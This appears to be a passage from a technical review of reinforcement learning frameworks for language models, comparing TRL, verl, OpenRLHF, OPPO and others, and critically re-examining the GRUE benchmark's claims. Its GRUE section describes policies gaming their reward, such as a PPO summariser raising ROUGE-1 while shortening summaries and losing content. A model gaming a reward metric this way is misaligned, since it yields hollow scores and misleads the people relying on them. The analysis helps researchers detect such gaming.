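TRL, Hugging Face's library, is the simplest of these. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes it as using PyTorch directly for both training and generation. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found that TRL can now also generate with vLLM, in which case it corrects by default for differences between the probabilities computed by vLLM and by the training program.

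trlX extended training to models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). It has since dropped out of most comparisons. *MindSpeed RL* (2025) left it out of its speed tests, together with DeepSpeed-Chat and the predecessor of Nvidia's NeMo RL, as less representative and already slower than verl and OpenRLHF.

### The cost of not waiting

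In an asynchronous system, some GPUs keep generating while others train, but this does not automatically save time. Suppose ten GPUs take 60 seconds to generate a batch and then 40 seconds to train on it. If both jobs scaled perfectly, six GPUs would take 100 seconds to generate a batch and the other four would take 100 seconds to train on one, so a round would take as long as before.

This saves time because generation scales badly with more GPUs. If a few long answers cause most of the delay, four GPUs might finish generating in 75 seconds while the other six train in 67, so the round would take 75 seconds instead of 100. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, report that adding hardware to a single copy of the generating program soon stops helping. They run several copies instead and queue the finished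 answers for the training program.

The drawback is that the samples are out of date by the time they are used for training. If four batches are already in the queue, the policy is updated four times before it trains on a new one. PPO's importance ratio corrects for some of this. But if a token's probability rises by 20% in each of five updates before training on the text begins, its ratio starts at about 2.5, and clipping blocks any further increase in its probability.

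Systems therefore limit the delay. Chikhi and colleagues start no new batches when the queue gets too full, and they regularly send new weights to the generating programs. AReaL limits which new answers may start and interrupts unfinished answers to load new weights, so a single answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. AReaL also uses a version of PPO adapted to stale samples.

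It is unclear how much staleness is harmful. Yan and colleagues found that a delay of five steps slowed learning and lowered the final quality, while Chikhi and colleagues saw no harm with their limits in place. Short delays may be safe even if long ones aren't, which would fit with PPO's usual practice of making several updates from one batch. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, conclude that the acceptable delay depends on the update rule and on what the program stores with each sample.

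Short answers also finish first, so a program that trains on whatever is ready will get too many of them at the start, and too many prompts from subjects where answers are short. Zhang and colleagues describe a system, Apriel-Reasoner, that adjusts how often it samples each subject to keep the finished answers in the intended proportions.

As a compromise, OPPO starts a few more prompts than it needs, trains on the first answers to finish, and carries the unfinished ones over to the next step. It also passes partial answers to the reward model, which can start processing them before the policy finishes generating. In Yan and colleagues' test, 78% of answers were not delayed and 20% were delayed by one step.

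OPPO adjusts the number of extra prompts during training, but the paper is inconsistent about how. When the reward is improving, its formula raises the number but its pseudocode lowers it.

### How much faster the newer frameworks are

Most published speed comparisons come from people promoting a new system. An exception is *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta that was choosing between TRL and verl for its own use. When training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model with GRPO, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on a moderation task, and TRL processed 1,854. On GSM8K, verl processed 1,500 and TRL 730.

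*RLHFSpec* (2025) tests a system built on verl that speeds up generation by drafting several tokens and having the policy check them together. The table compares its results with the others, but the ratios measure different things, including tokens per second, time per step and time to reach a given reward.

| Who measured | Comparison | Setting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | OpenRLHF over DeepSpeed-Chat | PPO, Llama 2, 7B to 70B, 16 or 32 A800 GPUs | 1.8 to 2.5 |
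| Liu and colleagues | verl over TRL | GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | OPPO over TRL | PPO, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, 4 or 8 GPUs | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | OPPO over verl | Time per step, same hardware | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | OPPO over AReaL | Time per step, same hardware | 1.1 |
| *RLHFSpec* | RLHFSpec over OpenRLHF | Chat and mathematics prompts | up to 3.0 |
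| *RLHFSpec* | RLHFSpec over verl | Chat and mathematics prompts | up to 1.5 |
| Chikhi and colleagues | Their system over verl | GRPO, Qwen3, Huawei Ascend chips | up to 2.7 |

Liu and colleagues had no obvious stake in the result, but they call the settings comparable without saying, alongside the results, how many GPUs they used or whether TRL was generating with vLLM. If TRL wasn't using vLLM, that alone may explain much of the gap.

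Yan and colleagues report that with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight H200 GPUs and a batch of 112, OPPO reached a reward of 4.17 in 2,300 minutes, while TRL took 4,300. With the 3-billion-parameter version on eight A100s, OPPO took 5,200 minutes to reach 5.12, while TRL took 13,000. These figures are averages over five runs, and the final rewards were about the same. Carrying over long answers helped most, cutting the 7B time from 4,200 to 2,700 minutes when used alone. Early scoring alone cut it to 3,500.

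The comparison with TRL seems honest but makes OPPO look better because TRL was a slow baseline. OPPO's advantage was only about 20–25% over verl and 10% over AReaL. The gap with TRL also depends on the hardware. On two machines with four smaller GPUs each, OPPO was 4.5 times as fast as TRL.

Competing frameworks are also hard to configure well. Hu and colleagues tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed bugs in it, so their comparison was more careful than most. RLHFSpec's large lead over OpenRLHF came partly from memory limits. *RLHFSpec* explains that OpenRLHF could not move model parameters off the GPU, so it had to train in smaller batches. Yet Hu and colleagues' 2024 example already included an option to move the reward and reference models' parameters off the GPU.

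A system's new idea may account for little of its reported speed-up. Chikhi and colleagues, for example, group prompts by predicted answer length, then mix the groups so that finished answers arrive steadily. Within their system, this scheduling reduced the time per iteration by 10.9%, while the complete system took up to 62.5% less time than verl. Most of that difference must come from the rest of the system or from how well each program runs on Ascend chips.

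These figures are not a good basis for predicting the gain on another project, but they all show TRL as the slow option in 2025, at least in the versions and settings tested. That may not matter for a small model on one machine, where a simple program is easier to change.

### What current frameworks cover

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked 14 frameworks for 18 kinds of support, from planning hardware to deciding which version of a model to keep. The 14 include the seven above but not RL4LMs, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* still listed a year earlier.

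All 14 frameworks have ways to speed up generation, distribute the updates, handle differences between the policy that generated a text and the one in training, and keep learning stable. All but DeepSpeed-Chat can recover a run after a failure. Eight help manage rewards from programs that check an answer, but none has a way to manage learned reward models, such as calibrating their scores or measuring their uncertainty.

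They can still use reward models, but this is a serious gap for preference training, where the reward model is the part most likely to go wrong. RL4LMs didn't fill the gap either, though it let users easily track many measures of quality besides the reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that their table shows only whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works.

Pan traced the code histories of seven frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo RL, AReaL, ROLL and slime. Six of them had changes between 13 and 17 October 2026, and OpenRLHF's latest change was on 17 September. Of 1,598 papers since January 2025 that proposed a general training method, only 37 had their method added to any of the seven frameworks.

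Simple changes to the loss were more common among the methods that toolkits adopted. TRL added GSPO, which replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer, within three days, and all seven toolkits now have it. Toolkits adopted a much smaller share of the methods for assigning credit and for choosing what to sample, four of 554. TRL added DPPO, which limits how much probability moves, as an experimental trainer and later removed it.

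The largest developers do not always use the popular frameworks. Pan read technical reports for 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. The reports name one of the seven frameworks for only four of these models: slime for GLM-4.5, AReaL for two models from the Ling and Ring family, and NeMo RL for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Most of the others used in-house systems.

### When the program passes for the algorithm

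Two toolkits can both offer "GRPO" but train differently. Suppose a group has a correct answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer of 900 tokens with an advantage of −1. If the toolkit averages over each answer's tokens and then over the answers, both answers have equal total weight. If it averages over all 1,000 tokens, the wrong answer has nine times the weight. This choice affects how strongly training discourages long wrong answers, so it can change the length of answers as well as their accuracy.

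*Rollout Cards* (2026) found that such defaults differ silently between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, and that TRL's configuration file alone offers five incompatible variants of GRPO. Pan reports that TRL changed its default to averaging over all tokens in August 2025, so upgrading the library could change an experiment without anyone editing it. TRL also sets the penalty for drift to zero by default, so a researcher who runs one method in TRL and another in a program with a penalty is also comparing two different objectives.

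Even the version of the program that generates the model's outputs can affect training. *Rollout Cards* cites a bug report in which OpenRLHF produced different reward curves with two versions of vLLM, despite using the same random seed. In another report, verl's rollouts were empty strings, and training continued anyway.

Ordinary noise makes these effects hard to spot. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points on the smaller benchmarks, mostly because of randomness in the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one run's peak score of 66.7% did not hold up under a more careful evaluation. Many published differences between training methods, including PPO's lead over DPO on broad tests, are smaller than this noise.

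Running every method in one program partly solves this problem. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) did this and found that the ranking of methods changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some disagreements between papers may therefore be real effects of model size. A shared program can still favour the method its developers tuned most carefully, so each method needs a similar amount of tuning.

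*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own answers. GRPO used compute more efficiently in two versions of verl and in Tinker, a separate training library. Because the result held in both libraries, it is unlikely to be due to one program's defaults.

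## GRUE: comparing training methods across seven tasks

GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation) was an early attempt to compare training methods within one program. Ramamurthy and colleagues used RL4LMs to train the same small models on seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, PPO, NLPO and combinations of these. Across the tasks, reinforcement learning usually helped when it followed supervised training, but usually did worse than supervised training when used alone. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which is that reinforcement learning is "generally better" than supervised training at aligning models with human preferences.

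### Seven tasks and two kinds of metric

Each task has one or more metrics for whether the text does its job and another for whether it reads naturally.

| Task | What the model writes | Task metrics | Naturalness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | A positive continuation of a review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity |
| CommonGen | A sentence using a list of concepts | CIDEr, ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, coverage | SPICE |
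| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | A summary of an article | SummaC, ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
| ToTTo | A description of highlighted table cells | BLEU, PARENT | BLEURT |
| Translation (WMT16) | German for an English text | TER, chrF, ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
| DailyDialog | The next reply in a conversation | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore |

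The metrics CIDEr and SPICE come from image captioning. CIDEr gives more weight to matching rare phrases, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that two sentences describe. PARENT compares a description with both the table and the reference, and SummaC estimates whether an article supports its summary. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and chrF compares short runs of characters.

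The paper's abstract refers to six tasks, but the body describes seven. The extra one is probably DailyDialog, since RL4LMs added a dialogue task only in November 2022.

Using several metrics makes reward hacking easier to notice, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. On news summaries, for example, PPO with ROUGE-1 as its reward raised the supervised model's ROUGE-1 from 0.411 to 0.417. But it also cut the average length from 68 to 46, and METEOR fell from 0.309 to 0.278, a loss of content that ROUGE-1 alone would not have shown.

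This protection is weaker when the metrics share a flaw. Translation has nine task metrics if each version of ROUGE counts separately, but all nine compare the output with the same reference. BERTScore, BLEURT and SPICE also compare the output with a reference, so six of the seven naturalness scores actually measure similarity to a reference too. The exception is the perplexity score for film reviews, which doesn't use one.

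### Models, rewards and raters

Ramamurthy and colleagues started with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for film reviews and T5-base (220 million) for the other tasks. They tested supervised training, PPO and NLPO separately, then PPO and NLPO from a warm start, meaning a model already given supervised training on the task. They also tested the original model with a suitable prompt and no further training.

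Each reinforcement learning run optimised one reward, but the evaluation used all the metrics for that task. On CommonGen, for instance, each method was used to train policies on six different rewards. The warm-started runs on CommonGen and news summaries had half as many reinforcement learning steps as the runs that started from the original model.

Crowdworkers rated the output for all the tasks but translation and NarrativeQA, five in total. Three people scored each text for fluency or coherence and for how well it did the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues paid at least $15 an hour and chose 56 workers through a qualifying round, which excluded people who often disagreed with the other raters or with one of the researchers.

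### What the summary table shows

The paper's summary table answers the same questions for every task. A dash means that there were no human ratings.

| Task | Needs a warm start | RL alone beats SFT: metrics | RL alone beats SFT: people | RL after SFT beats SFT: metrics | RL after SFT beats SFT: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CommonGen | yes | no | no | yes | no |
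| News summaries | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| ToTTo | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Translation | no | no | – | yes | – |
| NarrativeQA | yes | no | – | yes | – |
| DailyDialog | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on automatic metrics in only two of the seven tasks. Adding it after supervised training improved results in six tasks, and in three of the five tasks that people rated. The abstract's claim that reinforcement learning is "generally better" is therefore defensible only if it includes this combination, and it would mislead a reader deciding whether to skip supervised training.

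Even the two wins for reinforcement learning alone come with caveats. On film reviews, PPO and NLPO scored higher than supervised training in human ratings of sentiment, but neither difference was statistically significant, although the summary table counts the result as a win. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the supervised model for DailyDialog was poor, which would also explain why starting reinforcement learning from it did not help.

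Another problem with the film-review comparison is that its naturalness metric favours reinforcement learning. The metric measures how predictable a text is to GPT-2, and the drift penalty trains the policy to stay close to GPT-2. Supervised training has no such penalty. It raised perplexity from 32.2 to 35.5, so its text scored as less natural even though it learns from real reviews. Human raters saw almost no difference in coherence between the three methods.

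### The disagreement about summaries

The paper's main text says that reinforcement learning "tends to perform better than supervised training" on summarisation, but its summary table says the opposite. The appendix says the methods are on par on several metrics. The appendix's detailed results, some of which are below, support the appendix and the table better than the main text. In these results, SummaC measures whether the article supports the summary.

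| Summary | Reward | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | SummaC | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | – | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.993 | 84 |
| Original T5 | – | 0.372 | 0.256 | 0.654 | 55 |
| Supervised | – | 0.411 | 0.309 | 0.654 | 68 |
| PPO | ROUGE-1 | 0.410 | 0.276 | 0.622 | 47 |
| PPO | METEOR | 0.408 | 0.301 | 0.527 | 61 |
| Supervised, then PPO | ROUGE-1 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 46 |
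| Supervised, then PPO | METEOR | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.726 | 63 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | METEOR | 0.429 | 0.319 | 0.743 | 63 |

PPO alone roughly matched the supervised model on ROUGE-1 but scored lower on METEOR and factual support. People also preferred the supervised summaries, rating their coherence 4.25, compared with 3.94 for PPO and 4.03 for NLPO.

The appendix also claims that models trained with reinforcement learning are factually consistent, but this is true only of the warm-started ones. Without a warm start, every PPO and NLPO policy scored below the original T5 on SummaC, so training made their summaries less faithful to the article.

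The appendix also overstates the benefit of the combination. It reports that performance improved on all metrics, which is true with METEOR as the reward, but with ROUGE-1 as the reward, PPO lowered both METEOR and BLEU.

The human ratings look more like a tie than the "yes" that the summary table gives for adding reinforcement learning. NLPO raised the supervised model's coherence rating by 0.05 and lowered its quality rating by 0.01, while PPO lowered both slightly. Each average comes from 150 ratings. If individual ratings vary by about a point, the difference between two such averages is uncertain by about 0.12.

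The paper nevertheless reports a p-value of 0.009 for NLPO's 0.05 gain in coherence. In the same table, a gap of the same size between PPO and the human-written summaries has a p-value of 0.900. These two p-values can't both be right, and the film-review p-values had the same fault.

### Why some tasks need a warm start

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the policy already writes. On news summaries, T5 reached 90% of the supervised model's ROUGE-1 score before any further training, so many of its attempts were worth reinforcing. On CommonGen, it hardly ever wrote a proper sentence.

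The table below gives an example of this. Each model had to write a sentence using the words "apron", "cut", "hat", "kitchen" and "sausage". The ratings are averages over 100 sentences from each model.

| Training | Output for this example | Coherence | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | "generate a sentence with: apron cut hat kitchen sausage." | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| PPO | "sausage in the kitchen on an apron." | 2.84 | 3.03 |
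| NLPO | "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat" | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Supervised | "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen." | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| Supervised, then PPO | "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen." | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | "A man cuts sausage in a hat on an apron in the kitchen." | 4.25 | 4.16 |

The original T5 repeats its instructions, which include the required words, so metrics based on matching words give it some credit. PPO improves on this a little, but turning a list of words into a proper sentence takes several new choices at once, such as adding a subject, a verb and an article. If the policy hardly ever makes these choices together, there are almost no proper sentences to reward. Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the model complete sentences.

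NLPO can make this problem worse when the copy of the model that supplies its mask mostly repeats the prompt, because the mask may then exclude the small words needed to turn the list into a sentence. Ramamurthy and colleagues rank NLPO level with PPO or above it overall in human ratings, but on CommonGen without a warm start, people rated it more than 0.8 points lower than PPO.

ToTTo has the same copying problem, and the summary table says that NarrativeQA needs a warm start as well.

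The three T5 tasks that need a warm start may differ from summarisation and translation mainly in what T5 had already learned. Colin Raffel and others trained the original T5 partly on supervised examples from CNN/Daily Mail and of English–German translation. If GRUE used that standard release, its "untrained" model had already had a warm start on those two tasks. The finding would then be stronger than it appears in the paper, since DailyDialog would be the only T5 task on which reinforcement learning managed without supervised examples, and the supervised model it was compared with there was weak.

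### What reinforcement learning adds to a supervised model

On CommonGen, training the supervised model further with PPO, using METEOR as the reward, made it use more of the concepts and improved all its overlap scores. But people rated its sentences about 0.25 points lower for coherence and 0.19 lower for common sense than the supervised model's.

The sausage example suggests why. The supervised model left out "hat" and wrote a fairly ordinary sentence, while the other two models included it and wrote strange ones. The raters did not see the list of concepts, so they could notice the strangeness but could not give credit for including every word. A user who needed all five words might prefer the stranger sentence. The human study therefore shows that the extra coverage came with less natural sentences, but it doesn't show that the metrics were wrong.

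Scores on SPICE, the task's designated naturalness metric, were consistent with the raters' judgments. All 12 warm-started combinations of method and reward scored below the supervised model's 0.299, including the two trained with SPICE as the reward. Yet the summary table lists CommonGen as a win for supervised training plus RL on automatic metrics.

The choice of reward mattered a lot here. Only the METEOR reward raised the supervised model's CIDEr score on the test set, from 16.4 to 16.8 with PPO. PPO with CIDEr itself as the reward lowered the score to 15.5. One possible reason is that the policies sampled from their most probable tokens in training but used beam search in the test, contrary to the team's own advice. A team that had tried only the CIDEr reward would have concluded that reinforcement learning made the supervised model worse on that metric.

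It is also unclear how much of the improvement on other tasks came from the reward and how much from Choshen and colleagues' peakiness effect, in which training makes a model more certain of its existing choices whatever the reward. This effect could have influenced the results for news summaries in GRUE, because the models sampled their test summaries at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, a more certain policy would write fewer unlikely words and might score higher. All three rewards raised SummaC by similar amounts after supervised training, which fits this explanation. But the unsupervised policies lost factual support during the same kind of training, so greater certainty cannot explain everything. GRUE did not include a run with a constant reward, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

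### NLPO's clean sweep

In the summary table, NLPO also beats PPO after supervised training on every task, as judged by both metrics and people. The detailed results for CommonGen don't support this. With METEOR as the reward, PPO scored slightly higher on all eight test metrics. Averaged over all six rewards, PPO scored higher on six of the eight.

NLPO came out slightly ahead of PPO on news summaries, but for each reward, Ramamurthy and colleagues used the validation set to choose the best of six NLPO settings and the best of only two PPO settings. With differences this small, the extra choice could account for much of the lead.

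The human ratings are more favorable to NLPO. After a warm start, its CommonGen sentences scored 0.11 higher than PPO's for coherence and 0.13 higher for common sense. Its news summaries scored 0.09 higher for coherence and 0.01 higher for quality. All four differences favor NLPO, so it may have a small advantage, but they are too small to show that it beats PPO on every measure.

### A small model against larger ones on ToTTo

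Ramamurthy and colleagues report that T5-base, trained with supervision and then with NLPO, outperformed every model on the ToTTo leaderboard at the time. Many of those models had at least 3 billion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as T5-base. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning uses parameters efficiently.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the result, though the result may well be right. The larger models were other teams' systems, which could have differed in many ways besides size and the use of reinforcement learning. GRUE's policies were also trained directly on task metrics, while a supervised model learns to predict the reference text and isn't rewarded for a high BLEU score. Training on a metric should give some advantage on it, but a higher score need not mean better descriptions.

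A fairer test would give a 3-billion-parameter model the same NLPO training and have people compare all the versions. If the larger model gained as much, the leaderboard result would mainly show that larger models had not yet had this training. GRUE's human study supports part of the claim, since people rated the combination above supervised training alone on ToTTo, but that comparison used models of the same size.

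Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries is better evidence for the general idea. They based the reward on human judgements and had people judge the results, so the small model's advantage over a larger supervised one did not depend on an overlap score.

### How far to trust the benchmark

News summarisation is the clearest case in which a high overlap score can mean little. Copying the first three sentences of the article gives a METEOR score of 0.333, higher than any trained model. It also gets nearly full marks for factual support, because the sentences come from the article itself. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy, and a policy that did the same could score well on both metrics.

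Rewarding similarity to the human-written reference summaries is also a questionable way to pursue human preferences, because people liked the supervised model's summaries more. They rated the references 3.89 for coherence and 3.77 for quality, compared with 4.25 and 3.99 for the supervised model. The references are short highlights that accompany the articles, and raters may have found them abrupt.

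But the human ratings are not fully reliable either. For news summaries, raters did not have to read the whole article and could score a summary after 15 seconds. They could judge its fluency, but most could hardly have checked its accuracy.

Agreement between raters was also low. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.28 on news summaries and from almost 0 to 0.39 on CommonGen. These values overstate the disagreement because the paper calculates alpha separately for each model, and when nearly all of a model's sentences are good, raters have few real differences to agree on. The highest values on CommonGen were for the original T5, whose output was often nonsense. Averaging hundreds of ratings can still reveal a two-point gap between a broken model and a working one, but it can't reliably reveal a gap of a tenth of a point between PPO and NLPO.

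The small models are a further limitation. Using one starting model per task is a strength of GRUE because it isolates the effect of the training method, but it also means the results don't show whether the ranking would hold for a larger model, or for one that can already follow instructions and so may need less of a warm start.

### What compares training methods now

Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced GRUE as the first leaderboard-style evaluation of reinforcement learning algorithms for language tasks. On the project's website, they call it "ever-evolving", but the description there lists no submissions from other teams. The comparisons of PPO with DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE in the following years used other tests. GRUE seems not to have become the common standard they hoped for.

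Part of the reason is probably that GRUE trains a separate model for each task and usually scores it on metrics closely related to its reward, while later studies train one general assistant and test it on many skills. Ivison and colleagues used 11 benchmarks covering areas such as coding, safety and truthfulness. A policy can't do well across such a collection just by exploiting one overlap score, and the wider testing can reveal damage to skills that the training did not target.

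However, many of these tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether people prefer them. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did when Hou and colleagues sampled more answers per prompt. For open-ended answers, evaluators therefore often ask people or a language model to choose between two systems' replies. Liu and colleagues point out that these arena-style rankings rest on the same kind of paired comparison as reward models. They therefore match the goal of preference training more closely, but the same bias can affect both the rankings and the reward models. If the judges and the people who supplied the training data both favour long answers, a policy that writes longer answers will be rated as better.

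Open post-training projects have also become more careful about relying on tests that developers see too often. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, released in late 2024, uses some evaluations during development and keeps others unseen until the end. GRUE separates validation and test examples only within each task, so it can't show whether a method tuned on one set of skills works on another.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found in 2026 that the ranking of methods changes with model size. GRUE could not have detected this because it used only one model size per task. It did average its results over several seeds, whereas some later papers on much larger models report only one run per setting, presumably because of the cost.

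Comparing named algorithms may be too coarse. Yang and colleagues complain that papers typically change a single component, such as the clipping rule or the advantage estimate, without relating it to the algorithm's other design choices. This makes it hard to tell whether two methods really differ. They cite a large study that tests baselines, normalisation and clipping separately. Such a study can show which part of a method produces a gain. GRUE's comparison of PPO with NLPO could do this only for the mask.

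None of these changes addresses conversations in which an early choice affects what the other person says later. DailyDialog gives the policy a fixed history and scores one reply, so the policy never learns how anyone would have responded. Marwa Abdulhai and others released LMRL-Gym in 2023 to fill this gap. Its eight tasks use text games and dialogues that last several turns, and a useful question may bring no reward until much later. The next state depends on the other speaker or the game as well as on the policy's own words, so assigning credit is harder than in any of GRUE's seven tasks.
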